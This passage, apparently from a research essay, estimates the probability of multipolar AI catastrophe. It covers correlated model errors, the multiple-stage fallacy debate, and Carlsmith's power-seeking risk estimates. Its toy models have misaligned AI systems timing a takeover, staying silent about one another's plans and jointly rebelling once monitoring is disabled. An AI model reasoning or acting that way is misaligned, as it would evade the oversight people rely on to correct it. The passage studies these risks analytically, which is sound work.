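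Results on other tasks are mixed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates. Errors had a correlation of 0.91 between repeated answers from one model and 0.59 between different models, so switching models helped only a little. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that, contrary to the usual trend, stronger models wrote programs whose failures were less like those of other models. Several programs from the same model still tended to fail on the same inputs.

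### From shared errors to shared goals

Shared errors are only indirect evidence that models have similar goals. They suggest that the models' training had a lot in common, and similar training might produce similar goals. But a model can be wrong about chemistry for reasons unrelated to its goals. Most of these studies also used questions with a fixed set of answers under ordinary conditions, but a dangerous goal might show up only in unusual conditions, when a system had some real power to act on it.

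*Utility Engineering* (2025) comes closer to measuring goals. It uses models' choices between possible outcomes to calculate a utility for each outcome, a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Larger models had more similar utilities, even across different model families. The paper suggests this is because developers train their models on overlapping data. If these utilities were the goals of future systems, the systems having many different owners would be weak evidence that their goals were independent.

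The preferences that models express in tests may not be goals that motivate them elsewhere. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would produce better work in exchange for outcomes they had said they preferred, and concluded that consistent choices in a test are not evidence of such motivation. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changed with its deployment context. This favours independence, since different owners will use their systems in different contexts, but it also makes it harder to say that a model has a single set of goals to compare.

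AI agents can cooperate without having many owners. In July 2026, for example, many agents belonging to a single developer acted together in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face.

The probability of independent goals is therefore hard to estimate when AI systems have many owners. The evidence is strong enough to rule out treating each company's system as statistically independent of the others. It is much weaker evidence that the systems would share a goal, and weaker still that they would share a plan.

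### Would the systems expose or fight one another?

Independent goals could protect people, because a system that gains nothing from another's takeover has less reason to keep quiet about it. Suppose one system plans a takeover and ten others find out, each with a 20 per cent chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports is 89 per cent. If they are so alike that either all report or none do, the chance is 20 per cent.

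A system must also notice a plan before it can report it, so shared errors matter directly, whatever the systems' goals are. When Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it accepted wrong answers it would also have given. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that made similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness*, an explainer on the risks of using many AI agents together, warns that such a failure looks like success to the people in charge, who see several systems check the work and agree.

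Misaligned systems with different goals might also fight each other. If each one wants to use the whole world for its own purpose, every other system is as much an obstacle as humanity is. In a simple model, a system's chance of final victory is its chance of defeating humanity divided by the number of comparable systems competing.

Suppose there is one such system today, with a 1 per cent chance of defeating humanity, and that chance doubles every year. If the number of systems grows by half each year, the system does better to wait. After six years it has a 64 per cent chance of defeating humanity but is one of about 11 systems, so its chance of final victory is about 5.6 per cent. If the number of systems triples each year, waiting one year cuts its chance from 1 per cent to about 0.7 per cent, so it does best to attack immediately, although it will almost certainly fail. People would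 then see repeated failed attacks, a kind of warning that most of the slow failure stories lack.

This model assumes that every system wants everything and has an equal chance of getting it. A system that would be satisfied with a small part of the world has less reason to hurry, and rivals might agree to divide the gains. Such agreements could be fragile, since each party would worry that another might attack first or expose the rest to win people's trust. But humans with conflicting aims keep some agreements, and AI systems might find ways to make promises that are easier to check. Fighting between powerful systems could also do terrible harm to people even if no system took over.

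Independent goals also don't rule out the kind of joint rebellion that Christiano describes. A made-up example shows how little the goals may matter. Ten systems have unrelated goals, but each values a successful rebellion at 10 points, a failed one at −20 and continued obedience at 1. Rebelling is therefore the better choice only if the chance of success is above 70 per cent. Each system puts that chance at 50 per cent, so all ten obey. Then a war disables much of the monitoring, and the value of a failed rebellion rises to −5. The threshold falls to 40 per cent, so all ten rebel.

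Conflicting goals could still keep the systems obedient. If they expected to fight over the result, each might value success at 4 points instead of 10. That would raise the threshold after the shock to about 67 per cent, and they would go on obeying. So independent goals make a joint rebellion less attractive, but a large enough shock can outweigh this.

### A worked example

The following numbers are invented to show how the four premises combine, and none of them is an estimate from evidence.

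| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 60% |
| Many owners | 80% if takeoff is slow, 30% if it is not |
| Weak regulation | 40% if takeoff is slow, 80% if it is not |
| Independent goals | 50% with many owners, 20% without |

The 20 per cent in the last row allows for a few owners whose systems serve customers with opposed interests. We assume for now that there are no other dependences. For example, once we know how fast takeoff is, the number of owners gives no further information about regulation.

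Out of 1,000 futures, 600 have a slow takeoff. Of those, 480 also have many owners, 192 of the 480 have weak regulation, and 96 of the 192 have independent goals. The joint probability is 9.6 per cent.

If we ignored the dependences between the premises, we would simply multiply their marginal probabilities. These are 60 per cent for slow takeoff, 60 per cent for many owners (480 of the slow futures and 120 of the fast ones), 56 per cent for weak regulation and 38 per cent for independent goals. The product is 7.7 per cent, which is about a fifth too low.

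Nearly all of this error comes from the link between owners and goals. For the first three premises alone, multiplication gives 20.2 per cent, close to the correct joint probability of 19.2. A slow takeoff raises the chance of many owners from 60 per cent to 80, but it lowers the chance of weak regulation from 56 per cent to 40, and the two effects almost cancel. No opposing effect offsets the error from the fourth premise, where multiplication uses the overall 38 per cent chance of independent goals. The story requires many owners, and in those futures the chance is 50 per cent.

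Links between the premises can change the joint probability without changing any of the marginals. Suppose that in a slow takeoff, weak regulation has a 45 per cent chance with many owners and a 20 per cent chance with few. The overall chance of weak regulation in a slow takeoff is still 40 per cent (80 per cent of 45, plus 20 per cent of 20), so every marginal stays the same, but the joint probability rises to 10.8 per cent.

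A different link between the premises lowers the joint probability. Systems with independent goals might report one another to regulators, which would make regulation more effective. Suppose that in slow takeoffs with many owners, weak regulation has a 30 per cent chance if goals are independent and 50 per cent if they aren't. The average is again 40 per cent and the marginal probabilities are unchanged, but the joint probability falls to 7.2 per cent.

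| Method | Joint probability |
|---|---|
| Multiplying the marginals | 7.7% |
| Chain rule with the original dependences | 9.6% |
| Adding a link from many owners to weak regulation | 10.8% |
| Adding a link from independent goals to better regulation instead | 7.2% |

These differences are small next to the uncertainty about one input, the probability of independent goals given many owners. If shared training makes systems so alike that this probability is 20 per cent, the joint probability with the original dependences is 3.8 per cent. If owners' instructions dominate and it is 80 per cent, the joint probability is 15.4 per cent. We can't tell from the research on shared errors which case is closer. At least with these numbers, an analyst would therefore learn more from better evidence about how training and instructions shape goals than from refining the other links.

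The answer also depends on the story. Gradual disempowerment requires all four premises, so the chance that its listed conditions all hold is 9.6 per cent. The Production Web and the Flash War don't require a slow takeoff. Fast-takeoff futures in which the other three premises hold add 4.8 percentage points (40 per cent × 30 per cent × 80 per cent × 50 per cent), which brings the figure for these two stories to 14.4 per cent. Weak regulation is the only premise on the list that Christiano's stories and the Flash Economy require, and it has a 56 per cent chance. We can infer very little from that about how likely those stories are, because they depend mostly on conditions outside the list, such as misalignment.

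## The multiple-stage fallacy objection and its replies

The worked example gave the conditions for gradual disempowerment a 9.6 per cent chance, although each of the four probabilities multiplied to get that figure was at least 40 per cent. With ten conditions instead of four, the result could easily have been below 1 per cent. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* (2016), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that nobody should estimate probabilities this way. He describes the fallacy as listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each one a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. This method makes almost any event look unlikely, including events that go on to happen.

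### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example comes from American politics. In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who edited the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of becoming the Republican candidate for president. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument on the reference site Arbital, lists the six stages Silver thought Trump had to pass: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Silver gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each stage, and multiplying six 50 per cent chances gives about 1.6 per cent.

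By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Two were left, so Silver's method implied a 25 per cent chance, while prediction markets, where people bet on future events, implied about 75 per cent. Yudkowsky objects to assuming that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have only an even chance at each of the last two. He doesn't object much to the original 2 per cent, since Trump's success surprised many people.

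Silver did raise his estimate, but slowly. Morris (2016), in *Fortune*, reports that it was 12 or 13 per cent in early January, before any state had voted. In May Silver published a long account of what went wrong. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, reports that Silver admitted he had "acted like a pundit" instead of building a real statistical model, and thought he should have started at 10 to 12 per cent. Wang, another election forecaster, agreed about the missing model and said that clear signs had long pointed towards Trump. If they are right, Silver's main problem was too little evidence for his numbers, and a single overall guess might have been just as bad.

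### What the errors are

Yudkowsky first complains that people multiply marginal probabilities where they need conditional ones. He suspects that Silver imagined the Trump of August 2015 trying to collect delegates, when Silver should have imagined a Trump who had already won several states. Early success was evidence of real support and also helped Trump directly. Wang wrote in *Did data journalism lose* that by January 2016 Trump had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to tilt the contest towards him.

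An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose there was a 20 per cent chance that Trump was a strong candidate, with a 90 per cent chance of passing each stage, and an 80 per cent chance that he was a weak one, with a 40 per cent chance of passing each. His chance at the first stage is then 50 per cent, as Silver said. But each success makes it more likely that he is strong, so the conditional probabilities rise from 50 per cent to 58, 68, 77, 83 and 87. The product of all six is 11 per cent, about seven times Silver's figure. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two is 72 per cent. A forecaster who used Silver's six stages and gave Trump a 50 per cent chance at the first could therefore still have been close to the markets in March.

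People can also know the rule and apply it too timidly. Yudkowsky thinks people update less on a success they only imagine than on one they have seen. His other example is a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman, who multiplied the probabilities of a long list of steps to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. Yudkowsky called it "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". A commenter on Yudkowsky's post explained why such a calculation is difficult. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3 per cent chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, which would also make it more likely that someone would develop the technology for revival. Few people could work out how an explanation like this changes each of about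 30 probabilities.

Another error is to treat a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed. Trump won so many delegates that nobody fought him at the convention, so Arbital counts the "endgame" as a stage he never had to pass. Yudkowsky's original post says that overlooked alternatives probably weren't critical in Silver's case. The two accounts differ partly in how they count stages, because a forecaster could either drop the last stage or keep it and treat a candidate with a majority of delegates as almost certain to pass. Both methods give the right answer, but a forecaster who rates the stage at 50 per cent regardless of the delegate count will get it wrong.

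The last two errors do the most damage when they occur together. People tend to avoid probabilities near 0 or 100 per cent, and a sceptic can exploit this by adding stages. Suppose the premise of many owners really has an 80 per cent chance of being true. A sceptic splits it into four parts: several companies can afford to build advanced AI, none of them gets far ahead, they don't merge, and no government takes them over. Each part sounds likely but uncertain, so the sceptic rates each at 80 per cent. The product is 41 per cent, so the premise has lost almost half its probability without any new evidence about AI companies.

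| Number of parts | Joint probability if each part gets 80% | Rating each part needs for a joint probability of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 64% | 89.4% |
| 4 | 41% | 94.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 97.8% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 98.9% |

Splitting a premise does no harm if the ratings for its parts are correspondingly higher. But someone who has read about overconfidence may be reluctant to say 97.8 per cent ten times. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the markets' 74 per cent chance that Trump would win the nomination. That figure required something like a 90 per cent chance that he would collect the remaining delegates and an 80 per cent chance that he would then win the convention. Yudkowsky says these numbers would have seemed overconfident without the markets.

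The table assumes that the original 80 per cent was right. If there is a 20 per cent chance of a merger, a 20 per cent chance of a government takeover when there is no merger, and so on, then 41 per cent is the better figure and the split has exposed a mistake in the original estimate. Arithmetic can't settle which estimate to trust. Estimates pulled towards the middle can also make the joint probability too high. If four stages each have a 5 per cent chance and a cautious analyst gives each one 20 per cent, the joint probability comes out 256 times too high.

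### Defences of the method

None of these errors makes the chain rule false. Some critics of the objection joke about a "multiple-stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that multiplying conditional probabilities is itself a mistake. If a multi-stage estimate is wrong, at least one input is wrong, a listed stage isn't required, or the total leaves out another route to the outcome. Anyone who rejects an estimate should therefore be able to say which number they would change or which route is missing.

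Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, asked for this kind of detail and answered the charges one at a time. He had used conditional probabilities, as he noted in a footnote to his calculation. For example, the collapse of society would probably bankrupt his cryonics provider, so he had estimated the chance of bankruptcy only for futures in which society survives. He had also considered how later steps depend on earlier ones. If people can simulate a brain, they probably have cheap and powerful computers, so he gave little weight to the worry that the simulation would cost too much to run. He saw no serious alternative to simulation, because he put the chance of physically reviving the frozen body below 0.1 per cent. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had chosen in advance how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

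Kaufman agreed that it is really hard to absorb an imagined success fully, and considered this a reason to take such predictions less seriously. He also conceded that his first attempt had included so many categories of "other" problems that their combined chance of causing failure reached 75 per cent. He reduced this in a later version, which Yudkowsky still regarded as a trick. Kaufman is more convincing on the charge of using marginal probabilities, since he answers it directly in a footnote. It is much harder to check whether he updated far enough, and his first concession suggests he wasn't sure.

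He also pointed out that two examples don't show whether the method usually helps or hurts. Silver's case is one election, and people remember it because the forecast failed publicly. To find a systematic bias, someone would have to collect many multi-stage forecasts, including the forgotten ones that turned out well, and compare them with direct forecasts of the same events. Kaufman's own evidence is the conversion funnel, a common business calculation that estimates how many visitors to a website will click, then register, then buy. He says funnel estimates do much better than guessing the final rate. In the comments on his Facebook post, a forecaster from the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters used the multi-stage method all the time.

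Both are anecdotes, and funnel forecasts can draw on data that AI forecasts lack. A company can count how many of yesterday's visitors dropped out at each step, and the visitors who reached the last step are exactly the people whose behaviour the conditional probability describes. AI forecasters have no such records of past worlds with advanced AI, many owners and weak regulation.

Several commenters on Yudkowsky's post disliked the name more than the argument. Calling multi-stage reasoning a fallacy lets people dismiss any calculation with several stages without finding a mistake in it. Yudkowsky invites this when he says that he has never used such reasoning and that others shouldn't. His specific complaints support a weaker conclusion, that multi-stage estimates tend to be too low when the stages are positively correlated, optional or numerous.

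### The same errors in reverse

People who think AI risk is high often call it disjunctive, meaning that any one of several routes would be enough for disaster. This kind of argument can overstate a risk as easily as a list of required stages can understate it. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to disaster and gives each a 10 per cent chance, because anything lower feels overconfident. The chance of at least one disaster is then 65 per cent. If each route really has a 2 per cent chance, the combined chance is only 18 per cent.

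Routes can also overlap, or one route can be described twice. The same competition between companies drives every version of the Production Web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, so treating three versions as three independent chances of disaster would overstate the total probability.

Another common argument is that many AI systems mean many chances of disaster. If each of n systems independently has a probability p of causing one, the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. *Safety Cases* (2024), a paper on how developers could argue that an AI system is safe enough to use, calls this model naive because developers would react to a failed attempt. It considers a strict policy under which developers withdraw all their systems once they observe a clear and competent attempt at catastrophe. A catastrophe can then happen only if an attempt succeeds before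 developers catch another.

The policy can greatly reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. Suppose 100 systems make attempts one after another, and each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding, a 38 per cent chance of getting caught and a 60 per cent chance of failing unnoticed. Without any reaction, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87 per cent. With the strict policy it is 2 ÷ 40, or 5 per cent, because a success has to come before the first discovery, and each attempt is 19 times as likely to be discovered as to succeed. The lower figure assumes that developers recognise what they have caught and withdraw everything, including from customers who depend on it. It also assumes that the systems don't coordinate, whereas in Christiano's stories they wait and act at the same moment.

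Survival can also be written as a conjunction, since it requires people to avoid every disaster. Critch's warning that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero fits this pattern, though he was talking about degrees of alignment, not the probability of survival. Read as a survival estimate, it means that society faces a million decisions, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending in irreversible disaster. If the decisions are independent, the chance of surviving them all is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

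That answer depends almost entirely on independence. Suppose the risk is the same for every decision but nobody knows how large it is. An analyst starts with an average estimate of 1 in 10,000 and allows that the true figure might be much lower or higher. Each safe decision is then evidence that the risk is low. With one standard choice of starting beliefs (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 9,999), the estimated risk falls to 1 in 20,000 after 10,000 safe decisions, and the chance of surviving all one million is:

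9,999 / (9,999 + 1,000,000) ≈ 1 per cent

Both calculations give the first decision the same risk, but the second makes survival more than 10⁴¹ times as likely. A one per cent chance of survival is still alarming, so Critch's worry remains. The correction also works only if later decisions resemble earlier ones. If AI systems behaved well only while people could still correct them, a long safe record would be poor evidence of how they would behave afterwards.

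Correlation can also lower the chance of survival, because safeguards that share a fault can all fail at once. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies this to methods of aligning AI, such as training on human feedback, having AI systems debate each other, and inspecting a model's internal workings. It considers weaknesses that several methods might share, such as a tendency of AI systems to collude, developers' unwillingness to pay for safety, or answers that are no easier to check than to produce. Someone who multiplies the methods' failure rates may therefore commit a multiple-stage fallacy in favour of optimism.

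### Experiments on judging compound events

Psychologists have tested several of these tendencies, though mostly with short questions about familiar things. The best-known result, the conjunction fallacy, favours breaking a story into parts. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) told 142 students about a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

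Tversky and Kahneman found the same effect among 115 people at a forecasting conference in 1982. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the next year, and their average was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended, and their average was 0.47 per cent. Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate, although two events together can't be more probable than one of them alone. In stories like the Production Web, every step has a cause, so readers may find them more probable than they should.

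Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the Subjective Probability of Compound Events*, let people choose between bets. One bet paid if they drew a red marble from a bag in which half the marbles were red. A second paid if they drew red seven times in a row, replacing the marble each time, from a bag in which 90 per cent were red. Most people preferred the second bet to the first, although its chance of winning was 48 per cent. A third bet paid if they drew red at least once in seven tries from a bag in which 10 per cent were red. Most people preferred the first bet to the third, although the third had a 52 per cent chance of winning. People apparently stay too close to the probability of a single draw, so they overestimate the probability of conjunctions and underestimate that of disjunctions.

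Those results are a reason to multiply the probabilities explicitly. They don't answer Yudkowsky's objection, which is that people are bad at estimating the probability of each stage. The participants knew what was in the bags and the draws were independent, whereas people forecasting AI have to supply each probability themselves.

*Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) is closer to his worry. Students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a particular cause. The average estimate for "natural causes" was 58 per cent, but when other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32 to 53 per cent, so the itemised estimates add up to 126 per cent of all deaths. The same inflation may affect a sceptic who itemises the ways a catastrophe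 story could fail, or someone who itemises the ways AI could go wrong.

Leaving items out has the opposite effect. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people a list of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each was to blame. With the full list, people attributed about 8 per cent of failures to "all other problems". When the researchers removed several major causes, that share should have grown to about 47 per cent, but people put it at only 14 per cent. This suggests that adding a percentage point or two for "other routes" at the end of a calculation may be much too little.

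Few studies compare broken-down estimates with direct ones, and the results are mixed. *Judgmental Decomposition* (MacGregor and Armstrong, 1994) reports 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten problems. Breaking a quantity into factors improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise it often made the estimates worse. The participants were estimating quantities with known answers, not the probability of a future event, so the benefit may not apply to the chance of an AI catastrophe, even if that chance is also extreme and very uncertain.

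### Where the objection affects the four premises

Ignoring other routes is the most serious of these errors for the multipolar stories. Slow takeoff is optional for six of the seven stories compared earlier. In the worked example, wrongly requiring it for the Production Web lowers the probability of its listed conditions by one-third, from 14.4 to 9.6 per cent. Requiring particular plot details would lower the estimate further. Companies abandon human-managed banks in only some versions of the Production Web, so making this a required stage with a 50 per cent chance would wrongly halve the estimate. Critch says it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind, as long as they eventually do.

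Under-updating matters less, and it doesn't always lower the answer, because some dependences in the worked example raise the conditional probabilities and others lower them. An analyst under-updates by, for example, moving only halfway from each marginal probability to the correct conditional one.

| Premises on which the analyst updates only halfway | Joint probability |
|---|---|
| None | 9.6% |
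| Many owners and independent goals | 7.4% |
| Weak regulation | 11.5% |
| All three | 8.9% |

Silver's mistake was larger because all six stages depended on how strong a candidate Trump was. The four AI premises have no obvious common factor that makes all of them more likely. If someone found one, such as a general inability of states to cooperate that led to both rival national AI projects and weak rules, under-updating would become a bigger problem.

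Middling probabilities could make the estimate too low or too high. If each of the four premises had a 90 per cent chance given the earlier ones, their joint probability would be 66 per cent, but a cautious analyst who gave each premise 70 per cent would get 24 per cent. In the worked example, 50 per cent for independent goals is a natural choice when the evidence is unclear, but it may be too high. If shared training made the true figure 5 per cent, the joint probability would be about 1 per cent instead of 9.6.

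Adding stages is harder to judge, because the four premises alone aren't enough for a catastrophe. Depending on the story, misalignment, failed bargaining, failure to correct the systems and an irreversible outcome may also be necessary. A reader of Critch's essay added that competition might not force everyone to automate, since large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers may turn against automation. These are real obstacles, and including them isn't necessarily motivated scepticism. But their effect depends heavily on the probabilities assigned to them. Four more conditions at 50 per cent each would reduce 9.6 per cent to 0.6 per cent, while four at 90 per cent each would reduce it only to 6.3 per cent.

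The added conditions also overlap with the ones already on the list, since weak regulation is a large part of failing to correct dangerous systems. Suppose people fail to correct dangerous systems in half of all futures, but in 80 per cent of those where the four premises hold. An analyst who multiplied 9.6 per cent by 50 per cent would get 4.8 per cent, counting much the same obstacle twice. The correct multiplier is 80 per cent, which gives 7.7 per cent.

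## Published estimates and the disputes over them

Nobody appears to have published a probability for the four premises together. The published estimates cover AI catastrophe in general or particular stories, and much of the dispute over them concerns the errors that Yudkowsky describes.

### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* contains the best-known calculation, Carlsmith's estimate of the probability that AI systems will disempower humanity by 2070 and so cause an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The AI systems he considers outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain by having power over people. Carlsmith's probability for each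 premise assumes that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage, such as more than $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
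| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022, a year after making the report public, Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5 per cent to more than 10. Fairly modest changes to the premises' probabilities can double the result. For example, raising both 40 per cent figures to 56 per cent gives about 10 per cent.

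Carlsmith's list of premises does not include many owners or slow takeoff. In an online discussion of Clarke and Martin's comparison, he explained that he meant the analysis to cover multipolar and unipolar cases, and fast and slow takeoffs, as long as misaligned systems seek power and this leads to catastrophe. The number of owners and the speed of takeoff affect how likely his premises are, because more developers mean more chances that one is careless, and a faster takeoff leaves less time to learn from failures.

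A multipolar world might also make the fifth premise less likely. Carlsmith considers cases where people can't remove a misaligned system, or won't accept the consequences of trying, and end up sharing power with it, which leaves them some control. But he thinks the situation would already be dire, and that a system with long-term goals would have reason to keep trying to gain power.

His estimate includes takeovers by a single system and leaves out stories such as gradual disempowerment, in which no system has to seek power. The probability of multipolar failure could therefore be higher or lower than his estimate.

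Carlsmith knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and took some precautions against it. He wrote a second version of the argument with fewer premises, and others framed around the chance of things going well. He also tried a model that drew each probability from a range. He calls his figure a lower bound because a disaster could happen even if some of the six premises were false. For instance, someone might build a power-seeking system out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. He warns that merging premises into a single broad question can hide how many things have to go wrong.

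He also gives two general reasons why his estimate might be too high. Predictions this specific about the future usually turn out wrong, and he mostly discusses the subject with friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both but found it difficult.

### The reviewers' estimates

Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked for reviews of a draft. Twelve reviewers gave figures, and their overall estimates range from 0.00002 per cent to more than 77 per cent. The table shows estimates for three of the six premises from Carlsmith and the ten reviewers whose answers fit the columns.

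| Reviewer | Systems feasible by 2070 | Alignment much harder | Humanity disempowered | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 15% | 30% | 0.4% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 40% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Wallace | 10% | 30% | 75% | 2% |
| Anonymous engineer | 90% | 80% | 90% | 2% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 50% | 50% | 3.5% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 40% | 40% | 5% |
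| Nanda | 65% | 70% | 64% | 9% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 50% | 12% |
| Lifland | 65% | 75% | 80% | 30% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 75% | 95% | 65% |

The other two were Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who gave the highest estimate, and an anonymous computer scientist who gave less than 0.001 per cent. The median of all twelve estimates is a little under 3 per cent, but the mean is about 17 per cent because three reviewers gave 30 per cent or more.

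Similar totals can come from very different opinions. Wallace and the anonymous engineer both arrive at about 2 per cent. Wallace doubts that such systems will exist by 2070, but is fairly pessimistic about what would happen if they did. The engineer is almost sure they will exist, but gives only a 10 per cent chance that they seek power in highly damaging ways, reasoning that early accidents would lead people to fix the problem. If such systems were certain to arrive before 2070, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17 per cent and the engineer's only to 2.5 per cent.

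Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because of two premises, to which he assigns 0.1 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Replacing each figure with Carlsmith's 40 per cent, and keeping Thorstad's other figures, raises the total to 0.7 per cent, about 32,000 times his estimate. The dispute is partly about instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would all have reason to seek power, since power helps with almost anything. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the case for AI catastrophe needs a strong version of this claim and that none of its leading defences establishes one. If he is right, that is a good reason to lower Carlsmith's estimate, but a weaker reason to go as low as one in a thousand, because the claim could be true even if its leading defences fail.

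The reviewers also disagreed about whether having many owners is dangerous. Aschenbrenner expected people to correct misaligned systems fairly easily unless takeoff was very fast or many systems kept up the same deception for a long time. He thought this partly because no single system would dominate, so people could get help from other AI. Lifland thought Carlsmith's approach gave too little weight to the problems that many actors cause. The two views are compatible if the systems that help people are aligned and few developers are careless, but they conflict if every developer's systems share the same fault, which is an exception Aschenbrenner makes.

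Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 per cent, well below his overall estimate of 65 per cent. The reviewers didn't have to calculate their overall estimates from the premises. Kokotajlo had said he was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, so his higher estimate could be a correction for it. The estimate could also include catastrophes that don't fit the premises.

### Soares on survival

Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, calls Carlsmith's report clear and well reasoned. He agrees that the risk is at least 5 per cent but thinks that figure is "much too low". He uses broader premises and gets 77 per cent by multiplying an 85 per cent chance that the systems become feasible, a 95 per cent chance of something like Carlsmith's alignment premise, and a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe once people deploy misaligned systems.

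In Carlsmith's argument, catastrophe needs six premises to be true, so people are safe if any one of them is false. Soares's main objection to this structure is that survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. He would list what people have to achieve and treat a failure at any point as enough for catastrophe. Lifland similarly wanted to ask how likely people are to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, because he thought that asking only whether they avoid catastrophe tends to produce risk estimates that are too low.

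Both structures can describe the same future. Carlsmith's fifth premise is that power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity, which means that people fail to stop it. They could fail by missing the early signs, disagreeing about what to do, or acting too late, and any one of these might be enough. So a list of conditions that must all hold can include one that could come true in several ways. Carlsmith's versions in positive terms help check for contradictions between the two structures, since the chances of survival and catastrophe should add up to 100 per cent.

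The two men's expectations probably explain more of the gap than the structure does. Once the systems are feasible, Soares's figures imply a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe and Carlsmith's imply 8 per cent. Soares expects people to respond so incompetently that they would probably fail even if alignment weren't very hard. He also thinks there is only a narrow range of ability in which a system can do great damage but people can still correct it, so he expects few useful warnings.

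### Do the reviewers' estimates rise and fall together?

In 2023 an analysis on the forum LessWrong used the reviews to argue that multi-stage estimates are usually too low. It converted each probability p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which spreads out values near 0 and 100 per cent, and then calculated the correlation between the reviewers' figures for each pair of Carlsmith's six premises. Of the 15 correlations, 13 were positive, so a reviewer who gave one premise a high probability tended to give the others high ones too.

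If the 15 correlations were independent and each was equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of two or fewer being negative would be 0.4 per cent. According to the analysis, this figure deserves almost no trust. The correlations come from the same few people, so they aren't independent. A low probability of getting a result by chance also doesn't necessarily make chance an unlikely explanation for it. The analysis leaves open whether the calculation would have been included if the result had gone the other way.

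The way the analysis handled the data is another reason for caution. It left out the anonymous computer scientist and spread Soares's two 95 per cent figures evenly across five premises, which guaranteed him a high figure, 97 or 98 per cent, on each. Thorstad's two tiny figures also have a large influence because they are so far from everyone else's. Without these two reviewers, 11 of the 15 correlations are positive, and alignment difficulty and disempowerment still have a correlation of about 0.7. The pattern therefore doesn't depend entirely on the extremes, but nine reviewers are too few to prove much.

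The analysis suggests that general beliefs affect how people judge several premises. Someone who expects sudden changes in many areas of life may think both that alignment will fail suddenly as systems improve and that a misaligned system could take over quickly. Someone who thinks society is bad at resisting strong incentives may expect companies both to build dangerous systems and to deploy them carelessly. When asked to suppose that an earlier premise turned out differently than they expected, these people change their mind about that premise but not about the general belief behind it.

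Another explanation concerns disagreement between people. A trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer should hesitate to bet against it on Boeing, even if her argument about Boeing is completely separate. Similarly, a sceptic who imagines Carlsmith's first three premises coming true should put more trust in the pessimists who expected them. This is difficult because the sceptic may not understand how the pessimists think and can only defer to them.

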